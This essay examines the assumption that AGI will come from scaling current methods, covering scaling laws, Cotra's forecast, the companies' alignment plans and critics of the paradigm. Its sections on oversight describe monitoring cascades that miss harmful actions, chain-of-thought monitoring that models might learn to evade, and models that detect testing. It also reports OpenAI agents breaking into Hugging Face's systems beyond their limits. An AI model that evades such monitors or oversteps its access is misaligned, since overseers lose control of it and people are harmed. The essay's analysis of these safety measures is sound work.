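*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, went further soon after GPT-3 came out. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that once developers have a simple network design that scales, they can keep training larger networks on more data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to keep reducing prediction error. A model can remove most of its error by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining errors occur where prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as in the last line of a detective story. So the small reductions in error that come late and take the most computation may be the ones that matter.

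This is a good explanation of how a dull training objective could produce interesting abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had made the related point that a small step towards the lowest possible loss might greatly improve quality. The explanation's weakness is the word "may", because nobody knew what loss a model would need to reason as well as a person, or whether it could reach that loss before developers ran out of training text or money.

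The scaling hypothesis is also narrower than the prosaic AGI assumption, which allows for better designs as well as bigger models. GPT-3's results were evidence for both, but the prosaic AGI assumption could still have been plausible if GPT-3 had performed much worse.

### The forecast from biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the idea to estimate when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would have taken at the time to train a neural network that does as much. The amount was enormous, so she worked out when falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms would make it affordable.

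Nobody knows how much training such a network needs, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and took a weighted average. One was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years.

Cotra's model assumes that the algorithms of 2020, or something continuous with them, would produce transformative AI if someone ran them on enough computers. It therefore assumes that prosaic AGI is possible and estimates when it will become affordable. The model treats new ideas mostly as a steady reduction in the cost of training, though Cotra also considered the chance of a breakthrough that makes an otherwise impossible training run feasible. Her dates aren't evidence that prosaic AGI is possible, and someone who thinks that no amount of computation would turn a 2020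 neural network into an AGI has no reason to accept them.

Cotra's central estimate was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) thinks most of the model did very well. Developers built giant data centres, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, and AI improved as developers used more computation. But the date now looks about twenty years too late to Alexander.

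Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. Her model assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while later estimates put the figure at about 200 per cent. She had based hers mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a network from 2012 had halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year. She lowered that figure partly because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed benchmark but not to a transformative AI that nobody has built yet. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she should have raised it. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

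Together with smaller errors, this meant that "effective" computation, which counts both bigger computers and better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. If transformative AI were twelve orders of magnitude away, it would take about 22 years to reach at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When another analyst, John Crox, put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, the model's forecast was 2030.

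There are two reasons to be careful with this verdict. First, AGI doesn't exist yet, so Alexander can only compare the corrected date with what informed people now expect, and both could be wrong. The model's central premise, that enough computation will produce AGI, is still untested. Second, the corrected figures support pure scaling less than they seem to. If computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, better algorithms account for nearly half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. That fits Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI, in which people keep improving familiar kinds of methods, much better than it fits the idea that developers only had to make GPT-3 bigger.

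Yudkowsky had objected to the forecast from the start. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. Alexander thinks no such paradigm has arrived. He counts the arrival of models that use more computation on each answer, around 2024, as a real change in the trend but too small to be what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky's conclusion that AGI would come sooner than Cotra said has still held up well, because existing methods improved faster than she expected.

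### Who changed their mind

A workshop report from February 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from making the model and its training data larger. Several were optimistic that the trend would continue in much larger models. The report is good evidence that people who studied language models were surprised, but it doesn't give the number who changed their view of AGI.

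Some people had to revise their expectations less. Dario Amodei, who worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3, had bet on this result. One participant in MIRI's 2021 conversations remembered Christiano being optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018.

GPT-3 shifted Yudkowsky's view slightly. In September 2021, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Cotra asked him why the GPT models didn't count in favour of Christiano's view, since each had been so much better than the last with little change in design. She said that the scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's performance. They had predicted its loss, but not which tasks it would be able to do. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for Amodei's and Christiano's views, since both had predicted more specifically than he had that it would work well.

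But he thought that someone who bets on a trend wins a little each time it continues and loses a lot when it stops. His example was the speed of computer processors, which rose for years and then stopped rising. People then redrew their graphs with a different measure and said that progress had continued. He suspected that something similar was happening with parameter counts. If progress came 60 per cent from algorithms and 40 per cent from size, he said, the news would look much the same, because the first impressive systems would still tend to be large.

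In another of the 2021 conversations, he said that GPT-3 wasn't enough to convince him that developers could reach human-level performance by extending the same architecture to 300 trillion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law couldn't have settled this, because it must break down before models get that large. At that size it gives a loss of 0.9, well below the 1.7 that they guessed might be the lowest possible.

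Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views had influenced Cotra's, took a position between confidence in the trend and Yudkowsky's doubts. The scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him "pretty confident of the next couple" but not of ten more. He and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement about GPT-4. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been terribly surprised if it followed the graphs on benchmarks but seemed not much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation, while Shulman expected people's impressions to keep following the benchmarks. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, most people who used it found it plainly smarter, as Shulman had expected. Yudkowsky, though, had thought a break was more likely to come somewhere before GPT-6 than at the next step.

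In 2022 Cotra moved her central estimate from 2050 to 2040. By her own account, most of the change came from thinking about the question more and talking about it with other people. Her case shows how easily the influence of GPT-3 and the impressive language models that followed can be overstated.

### The turn towards language models

In 2017 and 2018, alignment researchers usually applied their methods to game-playing agents or small networks trained for one experiment. By 2022, much of the new empirical work on alignment used large language models. This shift began before GPT-3 came out in 2020.

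In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Irving, had already applied learning from comparisons to GPT-2. They had a reason that didn't depend on scaling laws, since amplification and debate both need a learner that can handle questions and arguments in ordinary language, and language models were the first networks that came close. Hubinger's survey of 11 proposals appeared within days of the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 can't explain the survey either. Most of the proposals describe a generic trainable model, much as the 2018 designs did.

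The link is much clearer in later work. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed using a chat assistant, meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, as a test bed for alignment. They tried simple methods on models of different sizes to see which ones worked better as the models grew. On some tasks, models trained to rank answers from better to worse improved faster with size than models trained only to imitate good answers. This work applied the method of the scaling-law papers to alignment, and several of the same people did it. Askell, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Mann and Amodei had helped to write the GPT-3 paper before they moved to Anthropic.

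In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI went further and trained versions of GPT-3 itself on human demonstrations and comparisons of answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. GPT-3 clearly influenced this work, since it was the model the researchers were trying to align.

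Alignment researchers and scaling researchers had also been in contact from the beginning. Kaplan and colleagues thank Christiano and Cotra for discussions and for comments on drafts. The two groups probably influenced each other, but this contact doesn't show who persuaded whom of what.

For the rest of the field, the evidence is mostly a sequence of dates, and papers could look the same whatever their authors' reasons for switching to language models. Some researchers may have switched because scaling laws had convinced them that AGI would look like a larger GPT-3. Others may have switched because language models were the most capable systems they could access, or because experiments with them were quick to run.

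## How AI companies built the assumption into their alignment plans

OpenAI (2022), Anthropic (2023) and Google DeepMind (2025) published plans for aligning AGI. All three expected AGI, if it came soon, to come from the kind of system they were already building, but they differed in how openly they treated this as an assumption. OpenAI mentioned it mainly as a limitation of its plan. Anthropic argued from scaling laws that rapid progress would probably continue. Google DeepMind called the assumption "current paradigm continuation" and explained what would prove it wrong.

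### OpenAI in 2022

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling, wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Under their plan, OpenAI would train AI systems using human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate AI work, and finally train them to do alignment research.

OpenAI was already doing the first part with InstructGPT, its version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3's pretraining. But OpenAI didn't expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because people can't judge every task unaided. The second part of the plan addressed this problem, mainly through recursive reward modelling. In one early test, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms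 found 50 per cent more flaws in the summaries on average.

The third and most ambitious part was to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. OpenAI called this a more pragmatic goal than finding an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. It knew of no such method and thought finding one would be very hard. Researchers would mostly review the system's work, which OpenAI believed was much easier than producing it. The company thought language models suited the job because they had been trained on a lot of text about human values and didn't pursue goals of their own "out of the box", and because much alignment research consists of writing text or code.

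These are reasons to use language models as research assistants, but Leike and his co-authors gave no argument that AGI itself would resemble InstructGPT. They expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous", and listed the possibility of major discontinuities or paradigm shifts among the plan's five limitations. In that case, they wrote, most of what they had learned from models like InstructGPT "might not be directly useful".

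The third part of the plan makes the plan less dependent on the assumption than this caveat suggests. The assistant has to be a language model, but the AGI it helps to align could be something else, so the paradigm only needs to last until the assistants are good enough to help. But OpenAI conceded that even the least capable model able to help might be too dangerous to use if it weren't properly aligned.

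### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) did argue for the company's expectations. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI. In 2019, they had thought that progress might stall at any of five "walls": handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transferring skills between tasks, and long-term memory. By 2023, Anthropic considered several of these overcome, including the first two. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

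In a footnote, Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times as much computation. It guessed that the best models of 2023 had used 50 times as much as GPT-3, and that the next five years might bring a further thousandfold increase. Many of its staff felt that a jump that size could produce human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic concluded that the evidence supported a more than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

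Christiano had used the same figure in 2016, but without a deadline. Anthropic's estimate also depends heavily on intuition, as the company acknowledges in the footnote. Scaling laws relate improvement to the ratio between two amounts of computation, so it makes sense to count in tenfold steps. The expected thousandfold increase is three such steps, and the 250-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 2.4, so the expected jump was only about a quarter larger. The estimate leaves out better algorithms, which would make the jump bigger. Nobody could calculate whether that was enough for human-level AI, and Anthropic said that most of its internal disagreement was about this question.

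Anthropic also accepted that its picture might be completely wrong and that working on AI development might have biased its staff. It thought people should prepare anyway, because nobody could confidently dismiss the possibility that the picture was right. Christiano had earlier made much the same argument.

Anthropic concluded that safety researchers have to study the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only near the human level and methods such as debate don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how each method's results change as models grow. Anthropic chose several projects, including mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate the computations inside a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It called this a "big, risky bet", and made it because behavioural tests can hardly distinguish a safe model from one that is pretending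 to be safe. Another project was process-oriented learning, in which a model is rewarded for following steps that people understand and approve of, whatever the result.

Anthropic described its research as a portfolio covering scenarios in which alignment is easy, difficult or practically impossible. If alignment proved practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence for stopping the development of very advanced AI. In 2016, Christiano had described the same use for a failed attempt at alignment. The scenarios differ only in how hard alignment is, and the technical projects are almost all about neural networks, mostly language models, so the portfolio does little to protect against a new paradigm. However, Anthropic said it would change direction quickly if the evidence changed.

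### Google DeepMind's definition

Rohin Shah and 29 co-authors set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They list five assumptions, the first of which is that the current paradigm will continue. The others are that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, that automated research could speed up progress, and that capabilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in computation or research effort.

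They define current paradigm continuation as the assumption that today's way of developing frontier AI will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable "for the foreseeable future". By the current paradigm, they mean techniques that build on three ideas:

1. Scaling up computation and data is important.
2. Learning and search are the main ways to turn computation and data into capabilities.
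3. New algorithms matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

Their main examples are large language models and the deep RL systems that mastered Go. They also include the tools a language model can use and the software that turns it into an agent.

This definition excludes very little. The two rival paradigms they give as examples are systems that hardly learn at all, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, and human minds uploaded to computers. Even the brain-like algorithm that *Foom & Doom 2* expects, which wouldn't be prosaic, could count as a continuation of the current paradigm, since it would learn from data and benefit from computation.

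A broad definition makes the assumption more likely to be true but less useful for choosing alignment methods. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition to set the scope of their plan, which focuses on capabilities that foundation models (large pretrained networks such as language models) acquire through gradient descent. Evidence for the broad assumption therefore doesn't fully support the plan, since that assumption could hold even if AI moved outside the plan's scope.

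### Two objections and six claims

Shah and colleagues identify two objections that would each refute the assumption if true. One is that progress within the current paradigm will nearly stop before AI becomes capable of severe harm. The other is that a new paradigm will replace the current one. They answer the first objection with the first three claims in the table, and the second with the other three.

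| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| 1. Computation, data and better algorithms have driven long-run progress | Scaling laws, and a roughly fourfold yearly increase in the computation used for frontier training runs from 2010 to 2024 |
| 2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years | Projections of electricity, chips and data, with no clear sign that algorithms are improving more slowly |
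| 3. This growth will keep producing meaningful gains in capability | The paradigm's record so far |
| 4. The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and investment | Training costs that grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and 6.8 million enrolments in one company's AI courses in 2023 |
| 5. If it keeps delivering, people have less reason to invest in alternatives | Alternatives are riskier, take longer to pay off and could make existing data centres less useful |
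| 6. No mature alternative is close to as promising | Shah and colleagues know of none |

They chose a five-year horizon, to 2030, because they could make reasonably informed estimates over that period. They expect the paradigm to last longer but don't try to show that it will.

The second claim is surprising because fourfold growth a year is faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s. Shah and colleagues rely mostly on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that developers could probably carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. They would need data centre campuses that draw one to five gigawatts and would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which might be worthwhile because wages make up more than half of the world's economic output. If computation grows fourfold a year for five years, it increases about 1,000-fold. If algorithmic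 efficiency also doubles every eight months, as one estimate suggests it has, it increases about 180-fold over the same five years, and effective computation grows about 185,000-fold.

The third claim is the weak point in the answer to the first objection. Shah and colleagues consider the first claim strongly supported, but they say the third has only "reasonable support", since it extrapolates from past success. GPT-3 had shown that particular abilities are hard to predict even when the loss follows its predicted curve. The third claim also doesn't rule out the objection that progress will stall before AI can cause severe harm, because "meaningful" gains until 2030 might still end short of that point.

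The answer to the second objection is mostly that money and habit make a sudden switch to a very different kind of AI unlikely. A more similar design might face much less resistance. Shah and colleagues mention that transformers overtook convolutional networks, the established design for computer vision, once researchers had enough training data. They count both designs as part of the current paradigm, but the case shows that an established technique can lose its lead when a new one can use the same kind of chips and data. They also concede that rising costs could make cheaper alternatives more attractive, and that their argument isn't decisive because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts.

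### What happens if the assumption fails

Shah and colleagues expect that if progress hits a wall, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it was meant to prevent. They say the plan would then "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm takes over instead, they expect that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and that they will have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

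These two failures may be connected. Their fifth claim is that people have little reason to look for alternatives while the current paradigm delivers progress. If progress stalls, people will have more reason to look and will be more likely to find a new paradigm. The more serious failure could therefore follow a few years after a stall, which would give Google DeepMind some time to prepare, though it might not know what to prepare for.

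### From learning to oversight

Shah and colleagues make the clearest argument from the assumption to a research programme, starting from the role of learning and search in the paradigm. A system that learns or searches needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones, so they conclude that developers will need an accurate oversight signal, even when AI is more capable than the people overseeing it.

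This leads them to amplified oversight, which developed from amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. They want the oversight signal to be as good as the judgement of a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for an action and had unlimited time to reflect.

Even a good signal covers only the situations that come up in training, so Shah and colleagues add robust training, which means finding cases where the model fails and training on them. The signal is also expensive, so they add monitoring, in which a cheap system checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. As an invented example, suppose an AI takes a million actions, a cheap check costs one cent and a full check costs a dollar. Fully checking every action would cost $1 million. Running the cheap check on every action and the full check on the 1 per cent it flags would cost $20,000. But any harmful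 actions that the cheap check misses would never get a full check.

Both methods would work better with models that can estimate their own uncertainty, because those models could flag the cases most worth training on or checking. In case a model is misaligned despite these methods, Shah and colleagues also plan to limit its access and record what it does, as an employer might with an untrustworthy employee.

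This reasoning shows why developers need an oversight signal but doesn't guarantee that they can produce one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge serious theoretical difficulties in the worst case, but they expect amplified oversight to work on AI moderately more capable than its overseer, even if it wouldn't work on superintelligence.

They also want an "anytime" plan, one that developers could put into practice at short notice, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. This favours methods that fit easily into current training, even if slower research might provide stronger guarantees.

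### What the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues aim their plan at AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They defer two problems that could matter a great deal for more capable AI.

The first is goal drift. A model can learn from what it reads or works out during a task, without any change to its weights. If this in-context learning became powerful enough, the model might revise its basic concepts and, with them, its goals. For example, a medical AI trained to keep people healthy might develop a new theory of biology in which its old idea of health no longer makes sense. Its good behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what it did next. The plan does cover a different, more familiar case, in which a model has learned the wrong goal and nobody notices until it meets an unusual situation.

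They put off dealing with goal drift because current models seemed far from capable of it. In 2020, Cotra had named learning how to learn as a skill in which AI might trail people for a long time. The ARC-AGI benchmark tests that skill with puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, though leading models have since come close to full marks on its original version. Current designs also give up some capacity for long chains of reasoning in exchange for faster training, so goal drift might require a significantly new architecture.

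That last point shows why the definition of the paradigm matters. Under the broad definition, a new architecture would be another algorithmic innovation, so current paradigm continuation could remain true even if one of the reasons for deferring goal drift disappeared. Shah and colleagues recommend watching for improvements in this kind of learning.

The second deferred problem is superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect it to have capabilities that nobody has thought of yet, which would need new safety measures. They rely on continuous progress to give them warning, but they assume progress is continuous relative to computation and research effort, not time. If AI speeds up AI research, the warning could be short. Their answer is bootstrapping, where each generation of aligned AI helps align the next. This requires models that try to do the work well, because containing a misaligned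 model can prevent harm but doesn't make it a trustworthy researcher.

Shah and colleagues also recommend research outside their own plan because it could make AI safer, though it would take longer to produce results. This includes agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods. Agent foundations, MIRI's old programme, was once one of the field's main approaches and now appears as long-term research in a company's section on limitations. Shah and colleagues don't present any of this research as insurance against a new paradigm, although it might serve as that too.

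### Why the companies adopted it

The companies may have adopted the assumption because they believe it, because it gives them something to study, or because they had already committed to the paradigm, and all three reasons appear in the documents.

Anthropic probably held the assumption sincerely. Its founders had worked on scaling laws before they had a company to defend, and that research gave them better evidence than most forecasters have. Google DeepMind also called the current paradigm the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future.

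The pragmatic reason holds even if the belief is only partly right. Shah and colleagues say they couldn't develop an effective plan without a basic model of how developers will build AI. Anthropic thought researchers could easily spend their time on imaginary problems without real systems to test. Someone who gave the current paradigm a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI might still choose to study it for these reasons, which support working on current models but not excluding everything else.

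The companies had also chosen their approach long before they wrote the plans. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* reports that in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company realised around 2017 that it would need more and more computation and should concentrate on the research that scaled most easily. Key4biz objects that such accounts make an industrial strategy look like a law of nature. Anthropic said the early work on scaling was also meant to develop AI that could read and write, because such AI would be easier to train on questions about human values. Concern about alignment and the choice of paradigm seem to have influenced each other.

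A company that has spent billions on one approach has an obvious reason to believe it will work. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. The criticism is fair, since the essay has only one sentence about possible bias. Agreement between the three companies is also weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because they share this incentive, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and all three make the same kind of product.

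But the commitment is also evidence for the assumption, as Google DeepMind's fourth and fifth claims suggest. Companies that spend most of their money on large neural networks will probably keep building them, and they know more than outsiders about what they will build next. A plan for Google DeepMind's own systems only requires those systems to stay within the paradigm. It could be sensible even if someone else reached AGI by another route, though it would then offer little protection against that other system.

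Pragmatism is therefore the best justification for what the plans include. But none of the three includes serious work on AGI built in some other way, and commitment probably explains more of that omission than pragmatism does.

### The documents of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI was more confident than it had been in 2022 about how very capable AI would be built, but also more worried about aligning it. Pachocki says that in mid-2023, early results from a research project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which are pretrained language models that learn to work through a problem in a written chain of thought. He realised that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime, and that "we already see the shape of these systems". Christiano had argued in 2016 only that researchers could sketch a system that might work, whereas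 Pachocki was describing a kind of system that OpenAI already had. By his account, reasoning models were carrying out research projects three years after the RLSlow results, which supports Shah and colleagues' third claim for the first part of their five-year period.

He was much less confident about alignment. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". A Chinese article on the essay, 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, describes the weaknesses he sees in the two main methods. One method rewards good behaviour during RL, but the behaviour may not extend to situations that training didn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, following a rule against tricking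 people but ignoring other limits. The other method relies on good values a model learns in pretraining, but hard optimisation can weaken these until the model starts to rationalise its actions.

*An Alien Mind* keeps the third part of the 2022 plan. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary of the same title, Pachocki thinks people can steer AI progress and have so far steered it towards self-improving AI and automated alignment researchers.

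In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

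The guidelines show how closely safety work now follows the details of current training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they apply only to RL training and cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and keep records that a model can't alter. They should also track whether models can tell when they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training must stop. If live monitoring detects a serious problem, it should pause the run automatically.

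OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought. If training rewarded thoughts that looked good, the model might learn to hide the bad ones, and people would lose a useful way to monitor it. This is close to the opposite of Anthropic's advice in 2023 to reward a model for its process. The two approaches could be compatible in some systems, but the contrast shows that the best method can change a lot without a change of paradigm. Monitoring the chain of thought also depends on something much narrower than learning and search, since the AI has to do enough of its thinking in text that people can read. Key4biz reports that OpenAI already finds this kind of monitoring less effective as models improve.

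By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was depending heavily on secure test environments because, as it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

OpenAI then relied on the paradigm in its policy proposals too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wanted to base the limits on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, together with other tests.

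InfoCom writes that the proposed standards should cover different technical approaches. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a system that reached AGI in another way might have no meaningful score. Pachocki accepts that, even for current models, different labs' figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, the technique that convinced him in 2023 that such machines were coming.

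## The objection that AGI needs a different paradigm

Several well-known researchers expect AGI to come from a kind of AI that the leading companies aren't building. They accept that language models are useful and improving, but think the models lack something that general intelligence requires and that more computation and data won't supply. Even if they are right, the prosaic AGI assumption fails only if the missing piece is a new idea about how intelligence works.

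### The brain as a rival design

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues from the human cortex that there is a powerful learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and accounts for most of human intelligence. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the small genome, and they changed little after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has led to a simulation with any practical use.

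He also guesses that a human-level AGI could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He thinks superintelligence would follow within about two years of the new algorithm first doing anything impressive, after at most 30 person-years of further research.

The brain shows that a physical system can become generally intelligent without reading trillions of words. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Byrnes's view, because even if an undiscovered algorithm exists, language models could reach AGI before anyone finds it. It also isn't clear that the cortex works so differently from a transformer. One reader, who had modelled another part of the brain, thought both build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, the main differences lie in other brain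 regions, and AGI might be a language model with some extra parts.

Critics also ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. But he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize, which may have an elegant proof that is hard to find. This is a fair answer, but an algorithm that is hard to find may also remain undiscovered for decades, which would give language models more time to reach AGI first.

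### Learning after training

Byrnes doubts that language models will reach AGI because they learn mainly by imitating human text. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but he expects its benefits to run out near the limits of what people already know. To go further, an AI would need continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills as it works. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so anything it learns during a task exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

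In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that a context window can't substitute for continual learning. Developers train a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, whereas a person new to the subject could make progress after weeks of study because her brain would change as she learned.

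Byrnes's reason is that a transformer passes the context through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a token, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. A student can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. The model would have to build up all these concepts in one pass, then start again for the next token. It could write notes to itself, but Byrnes thinks they would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

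One commenter replied that written notes remove the limit on the number of steps. A model could work out one concept, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and build on it to work out the next. RL could train it to do this well. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that he doubted any text could convey eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. Another commenter agreed with him about the limit but attributed it to the transformer's design rather than imitation. A network that carried more information from one step to the next might not have the problem.

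Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. His argument is most convincing for work that requires many new concepts, each built on the last, and matters less for work that mostly recombines existing concepts. The first commenter thought AI research might be of the second kind, because people have already developed statistics and deep learning so thoroughly. If so, language models could automate much of AI research without the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind, and might then help discover it.

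Developers are also trying to add continual learning to language models. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will provide much of this ability and become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. A model can already save notes for later, or summarise its work when its context window fills up. Models differ in how well they use such notes. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to mention an irrelevant note about an apple, while Anthropic's Claude ignored it.

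Other methods change the weights. The usual difficulty is that training a model on something new can damage what it already knows. To address this, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a copy of the model that has a worked example in its context to guide the training of a copy that doesn't, so that the second copy learns to do the task without it. Byrnes has predicted that open-ended versions of self-distillation won't let language models invent useful concepts and store them in their own weights. Further work on such methods could prove this prediction wrong.

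People at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have a stake in the current approach, but they also see results that outsiders don't.

### What text leaves out

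Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, doesn't think language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still held this view. He thinks language models learn too little about the physical world because people seldom write down what everyone can see. A small child takes in an enormous amount of information through the eyes, and LeCun wants AI to learn how the world behaves from similar visual data, then use that knowledge to plan.

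In its chapter on embodied AI (AI with a body), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that text omits the ordinary facts that writers assume their readers know, and that even video can't teach an AI how to act. An AI that acts can test its beliefs about what causes what, while one that only watches mostly learns what tends to occur together. But the chapter accepts that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes.

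The best reply is that leading systems no longer learn only from text. Developers also train them on images, and use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. A model that writes code, runs it and reads the error message has acted on something and seen the consequences. It acts on a computer rather than in the physical world, so this does more to answer LeCun's doubts about office work than his doubts about robots. But if AGI means the ability to do most cognitive tasks, it might not require much physical skill.

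LeCun has also argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to go astray. If each token has a small independent chance *e* of an error that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 1,000, that probability is about 37 per cent. The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit current models well. A model can correct its mistakes, so an error needn't ruin the answer. Reasoning models often do better on hard problems when they write more, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

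### Reasoning and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has claimed since 2022 that scaling won't lead to AGI, and repeats the claim in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He thinks neural networks are good at finding statistical patterns but can't be relied on to follow abstract rules in unfamiliar cases. He expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and has long favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules.

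AAAI's chapter on reasoning states his worry precisely. A symbolic solver can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its premises, and engineers use such solvers to verify computer chips. A language model's reasoning is plausible and often right, but it comes with no such guarantee. Sixty-two per cent of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

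In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Telling the models the procedure for solving it didn't improve their performance. A person who was given the procedure and still failed would seem not to have understood it.

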